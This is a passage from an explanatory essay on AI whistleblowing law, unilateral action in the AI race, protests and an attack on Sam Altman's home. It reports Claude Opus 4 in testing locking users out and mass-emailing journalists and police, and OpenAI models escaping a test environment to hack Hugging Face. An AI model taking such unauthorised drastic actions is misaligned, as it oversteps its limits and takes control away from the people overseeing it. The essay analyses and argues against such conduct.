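The signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that staff should use such a process first if there was one, but wanted staff to remain free to speak publicly until one existed.

In a 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements with staff required them to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward (Luskin, 2025, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

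California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident that involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

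If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

The main gap in SB 53 is that it defines covered employees as only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside that work can still report a breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but she lacks the new protection for warning of a danger that breaks no rule. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow definition to late amendments. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. Leaking weights is far from a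 protected report, since the law requires large developers to publish how they guard unreleased weights against theft by insiders.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, runs a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a model's provider. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, and officials can question them through a secure inbox without learning who they are. Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch write that the Directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It also protects public disclosure in some situations, such as when there is an urgent public interest or the person risks retaliation.

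Someone can be allowed to use the EU tool without this protection. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says the protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law, so a researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract would probably have to rely on the AI Office to keep her identity secret.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it was still pending in November 2026, after he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond adequately to a substantial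 and specific danger. Luskin lists federal agencies, the Attorney General, Congress and the company itself as permitted recipients, but not journalists.

Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's standard to California's because an employee would not have to show that a danger was catastrophic or that anyone had broken the law. This looser standard should produce more warnings but also more false alarms, which is reasonable when the warnings go to officials who can check them. Congress could also weaken existing protection. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft that would protect whistleblowers but override state laws on model development for three years.

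### When the channel may fail

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the claim. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A regulator may be unwilling to act against an industry that its government depends on, but the lawsuit is some evidence that California is not too dependent on these companies to confront them.

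A regulator's powers may not fit the problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) points out that SB 53 did not apply to the July attack, so the Attorney General relied on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices instead. In Europe, the AI Office has been able to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". These talks may resolve an honest misunderstanding, but they could also give a company that is hiding something time to prepare its answer.

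If one authority can't or won't act, an employee can look for another before turning to the press. New York's Attorney General, for example, has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. It is reasonable to try a second authority if the first ignored the evidence, but if the first examined the evidence and rejected the claim, the employee has a reason to reconsider.

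Delay is a separate problem. The EU promises people who use its tool feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A company could release a model long before then. Security researchers deal with slow vendors by setting a publication date, but an AI company employee who did the same might lose her legal protection by publishing. Regulators could help by acknowledging urgent reports within days and saying when they expect to decide.

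If dozens of colleagues saw the same results and kept quiet, that is a reason for her not to report, but its strength depends on whether they were free to speak. Suppose ten colleagues judged the results independently, and she would otherwise put the chance of a serious danger at 50%. If each colleague would speak up about a real danger 50% of the time and about a false one 10% of the time, the silence of all ten lowers the chance of a real danger to about 0.3%. If contracts and fear of losing equity reduce those rates to 5% and 1%, the same silence lowers it only to 40%.

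Restrictive agreements therefore remove evidence that could restrain a mistaken whistleblower. If a company wants its staff to treat their colleagues' silence as a reason for restraint, it has to let those colleagues speak. Changing contracts may not be enough if employees still expect to be punished for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Even if the company's account is true, the firing may discourage colleagues who can't verify it from speaking.

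### A misreported test, step by step

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer in California reads the company's public report on a new model. The report lists a score of 20% on a test of skills needed to build a biological weapon, below the company's limit of 50%, but she remembers seeing a result of 60%.

An insider who notices that a published test score doesn't match the internal result should first look for an innocent explanation. The team may have found a fault in the test and run it again, or the published score may belong to a later version of the model. She can ask the person who ran the test, and keep a dated note of what she saw and where the company stores the results. She doesn't need to copy the test questions or the model's weights.

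If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can use the anonymous internal channel. A misleading score might breach SB 53, and her job makes her a covered employee. The company must send her monthly updates and normally share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone she accuses. When the first update arrives, it is a good time for her to decide whether the company is investigating seriously.

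Her next step is to report to the Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't require her to report internally first, so she can go there immediately if she fears a cover-up or the company plans to release the model within days. She should describe the two scores, say where the original record is, and include any explanation the company gave her. Officials can then compare the documents without deciding how dangerous AI is in general. Her report is exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law. The company could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a statement it made reasonably and in good faith would not be a violation. If the company offers the model in Europe, she could also use the AI Office's tool, with the limits on her protection described above.

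Going to the press is the last resort. If the authorities ignored strong evidence, or the model was about to be released with a dangerous ability that nobody had addressed, she might reasonably tell a journalist that the published score was false. She would lose SB 53's protection, so she should get legal advice first. Even then, the journalist needs to know about the discrepancy and see some proof of it, but doesn't need the test procedure. Leaking the weights would let outsiders repeat the test, but it would also give them the model she was worried about. An independent evaluator could instead repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

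Her case is easier than many because it depends on a fact that others can check. An employee who thinks her company is moving too fast is making a judgment, so her colleagues' honest disagreement should count for more.

### Should an AI model report wrongdoing on its own?

AI models increasingly work inside companies, where they too may come across evidence of misconduct. Anthropic described such a case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and behaviour. When testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and instructions to act boldly, it often took drastic steps, which could include locking users out of systems and sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

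In its 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude models to behave, Anthropic accepts that it might in principle be right for a model to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because it thinks that the model's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has not set up ways to handle such reports.

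The number of conversations strengthens the case for this rule. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day, one in a million reveals serious wrongdoing, and the model recognises it 90% of the time. If it also wrongly accuses someone in one of every 100,000 innocent conversations, it will make nine justified reports a day and about 100 false ones. A human employee with the same error rate might never make a false accusation in her career.

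The copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a forged document convinces one copy that a company has falsified a safety test, it will probably convince the others. A regulator who received the same accusation from fifty copies would therefore have little more evidence than from one. A model can still tell the user about its concern, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that the company has authorised, where a person can check the evidence before anyone outside hears the accusation.

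## Who is acting unilaterally, the companies that build AI or those who try to stop them?

Each side can accuse the other of acting unilaterally, because the answer depends on what counts as the default. If the default is that nobody builds an AI system that could kill or disempower humanity, then every company able to build one is a possible unilateralist, and the company least worried about the danger sets the risk for everyone. If the default is that development continues, the possible unilateralists are the critics, and if any one of them could block a system, the most pessimistic critic would decide for everyone.

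The curse and spoiling have the same mathematics, so the mathematics can't show which default is right. People tend to choose a default based on what they expect from AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes two common expectations in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). People who expect something like another industrial revolution want all of humanity to share in it, so to them blocking it looks like the drastic step. People who think superintelligent AI could destroy the world within three years wonder why anyone is building it at all.

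It is more useful to ask whether one party can decide the outcome alone, who would be harmed by a mistake, and whose agreement the action needs.

| Action | Can one party settle the outcome? | Who bears the harm of a mistake? | Whose agreement does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company launches a system it can't control | Yes | Everyone | Often only its own leaders' |
| A company halts its own work | No, since rivals can continue | Its staff, investors and customers, and everyone if a careless rival takes the lead | Its own leaders' |
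| An employee resigns | No | Mostly the employee | Nobody's |
| A country bans AI development at home | Only if it hosts nearly all capable developers | Its own people, and everyone if a careless country takes the lead | Its lawmakers' |
| Governments agree to pause together | No | Everyone who would have benefited from AI sooner | Every participating government's |

A company launching an AI system fits the description of a unilateralist best. Protesters fit it worst, since they can only ask developers to stop. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office at a few dozen to a couple of hundred people. Unlike protesters, a saboteur can stop a project without persuading anyone.

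Surveys give some idea of what people outside the companies think, but they can't replace asking those people to decide. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, but we can't infer from this how many would vote to stop.

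### One company's launch and one company's halt

A company that halts AI development can usually start again, but a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to recall. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that stopping too much would do far less harm than stopping too little. She offers both views as quick impressions, and the comparison of harms depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

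A company that halts its work can restart later, but it may not regain its position. If it leads by three months and halts for six while its rivals keep their pace, it restarts three months behind. The main objection to halting alone is that the lead then passes to somebody worse. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions such as close monitoring and delays are expensive, and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. He argues that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

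A simple model shows how much this objection depends on the facts. Suppose there are only two developers, one careful and one careless, and whichever first builds a superintelligent system decides the outcome for everyone. If the careless company is first, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe. A pause that bound both companies would cut that risk to 10%. If the careful company keeps working, the chance of such a pause is 10%. If it halts alone, the careless company will be first unless the halt helps bring about a pause for both.

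| Risk if the careful company is first | Chance that it is first | Overall risk if it keeps working | Chance of a joint pause needed to justify halting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| 20% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 46% | 10% |

In the first row, the halt would have to raise the chance of a joint pause from 10% to 51%, which is a lot to expect of one company. In the last row, the "careful" company is no safer than its rival, so any increase in that chance justifies the halt.

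The model also assumes that the careless company takes the same risks whether or not anyone is chasing it. If it slowed down once its rival had stopped, and its risk fell to 40%, the figure in the first row would drop from 51% to 34%. Such a slowdown is plausible with two companies. But if several companies were close together behind the leader, as Decker imagines, they would still be racing one another after the leader stopped.

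### When everyone agrees on the risk

The unilateralist's curse comes from disagreement, but companies can race without disagreeing. Suppose two companies both know that the chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither continues, 10% if one does and 15% if both do. Each would accept some extra risk to stay in the race, because it wants the profits or believes it would use the technology well.

| Extra risk each would accept to stay in the race | If its rival continues | If its rival halts | What would stop both |
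|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | Halts | Halts | Nothing more is needed |
| 5 to 10 points | Continues | Halts | Confidence that the other will halt too |
| 10 to 15 points | Continues | Continues | An agreement that someone enforces |
| More than 15 points | Continues | Continues | Pressure from outside, since both prefer racing |

If a company stops while its rival continues, it removes only 5 points of risk, so a company that would gladly stop if its rival did too may refuse to stop alone. If continuing is worth between 10 and 15 points of risk to each company, both would be better off if both stopped, but each would break a promise to stop unless somebody could punish it.

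The curse can start a race that would not otherwise happen. Suppose both companies are in the second row, but one wrongly believes that its system is safe. It continues whatever its rival does, so the rival continues too, despite having judged the danger correctly. Showing the mistaken company its error could end this race if each company then trusted the other to stop. In the third row, correcting errors would not end the race, because neither company has made one.

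### Promises to stop if others do

A conditional promise is meant for companies in the second row. On 21 March 2026, a group called StopTheRace.ai protested at major AI companies' offices, asking each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to stop too. Alexander explains in *Open Thread 424* that the protesters left out Google DeepMind because its head, Demis Hassabis, had already informally agreed to something similar in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment.

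Anthropic had recently become less willing to pause development alone. In its earlier safety policy, it had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the reasoning in the table, since a company without a lead expects its rivals to continue if it pauses. But if several closely matched companies adopt this policy, none has the lead that would oblige it to pause.

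The protesters ask for a promise that takes effect only if every company in the world agrees, which gives each company a veto and lets any one of them spoil the agreement. If ten companies each had a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would do so only 35% of the time. A promise that needed only the three leading companies would take effect 73% of the time, though the other seven could then catch up. A company also risks little by making the worldwide promise, because it will probably never have to keep it. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mostly raise awareness.

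In *Open Thread 427*, he also complains about the opposite confusion, the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. He accepts that there are good objections to a pause, but says public debate rarely reaches them because people keep repeating this claim.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Alexander reads as a call to coordinate on slowing AI progress. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. This step was easier to take alone than a halt because a company can admit evaluators without giving up its lead.

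Some commentators think such warnings are a ploy to raise share prices or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander answers that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show what the leaders will do when stopping becomes expensive, and their rivals need to know that before relying on a promise.

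Rivals also need a way to check that a company has slowed down. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of their error in predicting text, has improved over time. It wants other companies to do the same so that perplexity can measure the pace of progress (Zvi describes the proposal in *AI #196*). These figures cover the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so a company could respect a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable through later training. Inspections would be harder to evade, and the charitable fund SFF has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect one another.

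The companies' actions since then have been mixed. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December Amodei had published a second part of his essay, with a five-part plan for legislation and further steps that Anthropic had taken alone. OpenAI had begun to admit evaluators in some form. But in October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and Zvi judged it in *AI #191* to be weaker than a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic went public in November, so a halt would now also cost outside shareholders money.

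### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his label for three demands on people who take AI safety seriously. The first is that companies led by such people should stop even if they expect others to race on. The second is that employees who share the concern should quit, whether they work on safety or on making models more capable. The third is that a country that shares it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals don't.

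Alexander prefers a pause to racing. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which he writes that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He calls the effort to get a global pause Plan A, and what happens without one Plan C. Under Plan C, as Vitalik summarises it, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and concentrate on making one system safe, which they release at the last moment before the others catch up.

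Alexander argues that Plan A will probably fail, so much of humanity's chance of a good outcome depends on Plan C, which needs people who understand the danger to be working at the leading companies. A demand to stop unilaterally persuades only those who already care about the risk, and if they stop, the most dangerous technology is left to people who ignored the warning. He put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thought a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90% of the time.

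Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Alexander's best point is that people need to prepare for Plan A to fail, but he disagrees about what this means for one person or company. If every careful developer stopped, Plan C would suffer. But a few more departures might help both plans, because they would alert the public and slow the race. So the effect of everyone obeying a demand is a poor guide to the effect of one more person obeying it.

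Zvi also disagrees with Alexander about who has to justify themselves. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway, which researchers also use to defend publishing dangerous findings. In his view, the builders are departing from the default. Alexander starts from a race already under way, where a company departs from the default by withdrawing.

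Vitalik objects that any group could adopt Plan C. He compares it with an openly nationalistic call for America to win the race and finds that, apart from tone, the two are nearly the same. Both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that their own side is the good one, and that it must therefore build powerful AI first. He reminds Alexander of an old essay in which Alexander distinguished weapons that favour whoever is right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Vitalik wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and the world would not be better if every group that trusts itself raced ahead. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

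His objection fits closely with the unilateralist's curse. Plan C asks each company to judge whether it is one of the careful ones. That judgment can be wrong, and the companies that most overrate their own caution will be the most eager to win. Suppose five companies are racing and only one is safer than the rest. If each of the other four has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it is the safe one, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will race for that reason.

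Alexander replies that he favours bargains that benefit everyone, but that the better side doesn't have to surrender when a bargain fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He is also staying on Twitter, though he hates it, because if good people left, bad people would dominate public discussion.

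Pace thinks these comparisons miss what is wrong with joining the race. He imagines Mexican drug cartels arming themselves to overthrow the government. A second group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it foils the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another example, people fight a deadly social media platform by building an equally deadly one, which they intend to make safe once everybody has joined.

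The two sets of analogies differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would be good for Ukraine, but a second deadly platform would kill its users whoever owned it. One condition of the pure curse is that the result is equally good or bad whoever causes it. If that holds for superintelligence, a careful company protects nobody by building it first, and the last row of the earlier table applies. If careful developers are much safer than careless ones, Alexander's argument is strong, at least for a company with a real chance of being first.

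The analogies also concern different decision-makers. Alexander asks what a participant should do when no authority can stop the contest. Pace asks about participants too, such as someone deciding whether to join the second platform or condemn both, but in the Mexican example and another about nuclear weapons, he asks what a government should do about both sides. The answers can differ, because someone can consistently think that a government should halt every company and that a careful company may continue until a government does so.

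Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether Plan C could work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Alexander that he found it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve the problem alone with a lead of six to twelve months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will have even one month. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it means to race to build the most capable AI it can control, devote its lead to safety research, and then use the resulting system to take some decisive step on the world's behalf. Anthropic has not announced such a plan, but if CA23 is right, Plan C would end with one company deciding for everyone.

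Zvi doubts that companies that perform as poorly as today's could carry out the safety work, even if the method is sound. He adds that no one has settled what to do with a superintelligent system that obeys its makers. He still takes Plan C seriously, and he thinks the practical differences between him and Alexander are smaller than they appear.

CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour. The company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. A company that had stopped years ago would have had less influence on both. These benefits are hard to weigh against the speed that a strong competitor adds to the race, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

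### Resigning in protest

The demand that employees quit is much easier to meet than the demand that companies or countries stop, since one person can meet it at once. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he later pledged to donate his equity. Giving up money shows that a person making such a warning is sincere, because people seldom give up money to say something they don't believe, but it doesn't show that he is right.

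In *The Curve Bends You*, a report on an AI conference, Zvi credits Coxon's resignation, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and surrounding events with alarming staff at AI companies and alerting the public and Washington. The resignation and the attack came within about two months of each other, so nobody can tell how much the resignation achieved. Still, the reaction he describes is some evidence for his view that departures draw attention to the danger.

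When pessimistic employees resign, a company that listens to its staff can also become more likely to launch. Suppose staff estimate the value of a launch with independent, normally distributed errors, and the most pessimistic fifth resign. The average estimate among those who remain is about 0.35 standard deviations higher than the average before the resignations. If the true value is −1, measured in standard deviations of the error, the staff's average rises from about −1 to −0.65, although nobody has learned anything new.

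SURA asks both safety staff and other staff to leave, but the consequences differ. If a researcher who makes training faster resigns, the company slows down a little, unless it soon replaces her or a rival hires her. A company that loses a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour may go just as fast and miss more of that behaviour. The safety researcher therefore has a better reason to stay, provided her managers act on what she finds. But staying guarantees nothing. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI fired three of its safety employees in early October.

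Employees could also make conditional promises. A worried researcher might agree to resign only if fifty colleagues also resign, or if the company launches a model that has failed a test they all chose beforehand. A company would find fifty departures harder to ignore than one. Requiring others to join would also protect the researcher from acting on a mistake of her own, since she would leave only if many people who had seen the same evidence had reached the same conclusion.

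## Can drastic intervention against AI development be justified?

A drastic act against AI development can look justified to anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Almost any crime seems minor compared with that many deaths. Someone may even feel obliged to act if she believes in heroic responsibility, the view that a person remains answerable for the outcome even after alerting the proper authority.

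Someone planning a drastic act against AI development may be wrong that it would lower the risk at all, and this is the weak point in her case. An attack on an AI company could turn politicians against everyone who wants AI regulated, or make the company more secretive, while other people carried on the same research. High stakes increase the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success. Suppose the act would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million if she is right about its effect, and raise it by the same amount if she is wrong. With eight billion people alive, the act would save 1,600 lives on average if she has a 60% chance of being right, and cause 1,600 deaths on average if she has a 40% chance.

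The unilateralist's curse makes it almost certain that someone will mistake a harmful attack on AI development for a beneficial one, because millions of people have some view on AI risk. Suppose 10 million people each estimate the value of an attack, their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the attack's harm is four times the size of a typical error. Only about one person in 32,000, or 317 people in total, would think the attack does good. If each of them has a one in a hundred chance of acting, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Extreme errors are probably more common than the bell curve predicts, since a person in a mental health crisis can misjudge far more badly than most.

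Someone who concludes that violence would help, and finds almost nobody who agrees, should doubt her reasoning. Suppose she is 95% sure, and she knows the honest opinions of 20 people who fear AI as much as she does. Each of them would have a 30% chance of believing that violence would help if it really would, and a 5% chance of believing so if it would do harm. If all 20 think it would do harm, and they reached their views independently, her confidence should fall from 95% to about 4%. Official statements are weaker evidence, because an organisation would condemn violence in public whatever its members believed.

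People have a right not to be attacked, even when a forecast is frightening, so the case against violence doesn't rest only on estimates. If a forecast could justify violence, those who expect AI to cure most diseases could also justify attacking anyone who delays it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt. *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail* (Gold, 2026) reports that police found him carrying a manifesto that called for killing AI executives and their investors.

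California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but that the defence was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

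If his lawyer is right, the attack is poor evidence of what arguments about AI risk normally lead people to do. He also may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The suspect had no role in the group, but he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which also warns of extreme risks from AI, condemned the attack too.

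Many people on social media were delighted by the attack. Transformer contrasts their jokes and offers of support with the reaction of people who work on AI safety. Most of the approval seems to have come from anger at rich executives, so it is no evidence that the attack made anyone safer. But it shows how easily a person whose informed peers all disagree with him can find support elsewhere.

Transformer also describes how such an attack might seem the lesser of two evils to a young man who thinks superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He may see himself as the bystander in the trolley problem, who pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. But the bystander knows that the lever works, whereas nobody has good reason to think that killing a chief executive would stop his company, let alone all its rivals.

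Public speakers have a particular responsibility to avoid violent remarks, because the more people hear one, the more likely someone is to take it literally. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, parted ways with its new director of public engagement after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. Silence about the danger would not necessarily be safer. Decades of alarming messages about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect, and Transformer suggests that political organising gives frightened people a better alternative to violence.

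### Blockades and the necessity defence

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law in protest, without violence, and accepting the punishment. It differs from an attack in the ways that matter most for the unilateralist's curse. Police can clear a blocked doorway within hours, the protesters can't decide the outcome for everyone, and a court and the public can judge their reasons. The risk of jail also discourages people who are only slightly convinced that they are right.

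Stop AI, a group based in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI and describes itself as non-violent (KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025)). On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting from the pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

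Wynd Kaufmyn, a former college teacher of retirement age, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Kaufmyn said before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Her lawyer also subpoenaed Sam Altman, but the court threw out the subpoena.

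California's standard jury instructions make a necessity defense hard to prove. The defendant must show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also show that a reasonable person would have believed the act necessary. This requirement works much like a correction for the unilateralist's curse, because it replaces her own estimate with the judgment of people who have no stake in the case.

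In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had testified for her. The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds, according to her lawyer. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

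The necessity argument did not win Kaufmyn an acquittal. The verdict alone doesn't show what the jurors thought of the danger from AI, since they could have accepted that it was serious and still thought she had legal ways to oppose it. She has since turned to a legal route, campaigning outside City Hall because she thinks legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

Other protesters have used similar methods, including 13 students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A tactic can be dangerous even when it is used openly. A chained door, for example, could trap people in a fire. And a small group that could close a company for good by blocking its entrance every day would be deciding for everyone, however peacefully it behaved.

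A movement also can't guarantee how each member will behave. In December 2025 one member of Stop AI disappeared after San Francisco police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. The warning doesn't prove that he planned anything. At a press conference an hour before she was due to stand trial, Kaufmyn said the group was worried about him and asked him to get in touch.

### The OpenAI board's removal of Altman

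The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had the legal authority to act, which protesters lack. A non-profit board with six members then controlled OpenAI. On 17 November, four of them removed him as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

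The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the board's decision to dismiss Altman. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but had not held a full inquiry, told important stakeholders in advance or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Consulting others first might have helped them foresee the consequences.

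The vote is not a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, because no single director could have removed Altman. But a majority can share a mistake, and the four who voted to remove him seem to have misjudged how staff and investors would react. Helen Toner, one of the four, later explained that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he learned of it. They could still have prepared a fuller explanation and consulted a few people in confidence before acting.

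Altman's return doesn't prove that the directors were wrong about him. Many employees had valuable shares at stake, so their revolt is weak evidence of his honesty. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, several witnesses called Altman dishonest, and former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley testified about the board's concerns (AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development, so the case shows more about how a board should use its authority than about whether it should halt dangerous work.

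### Pivotal acts

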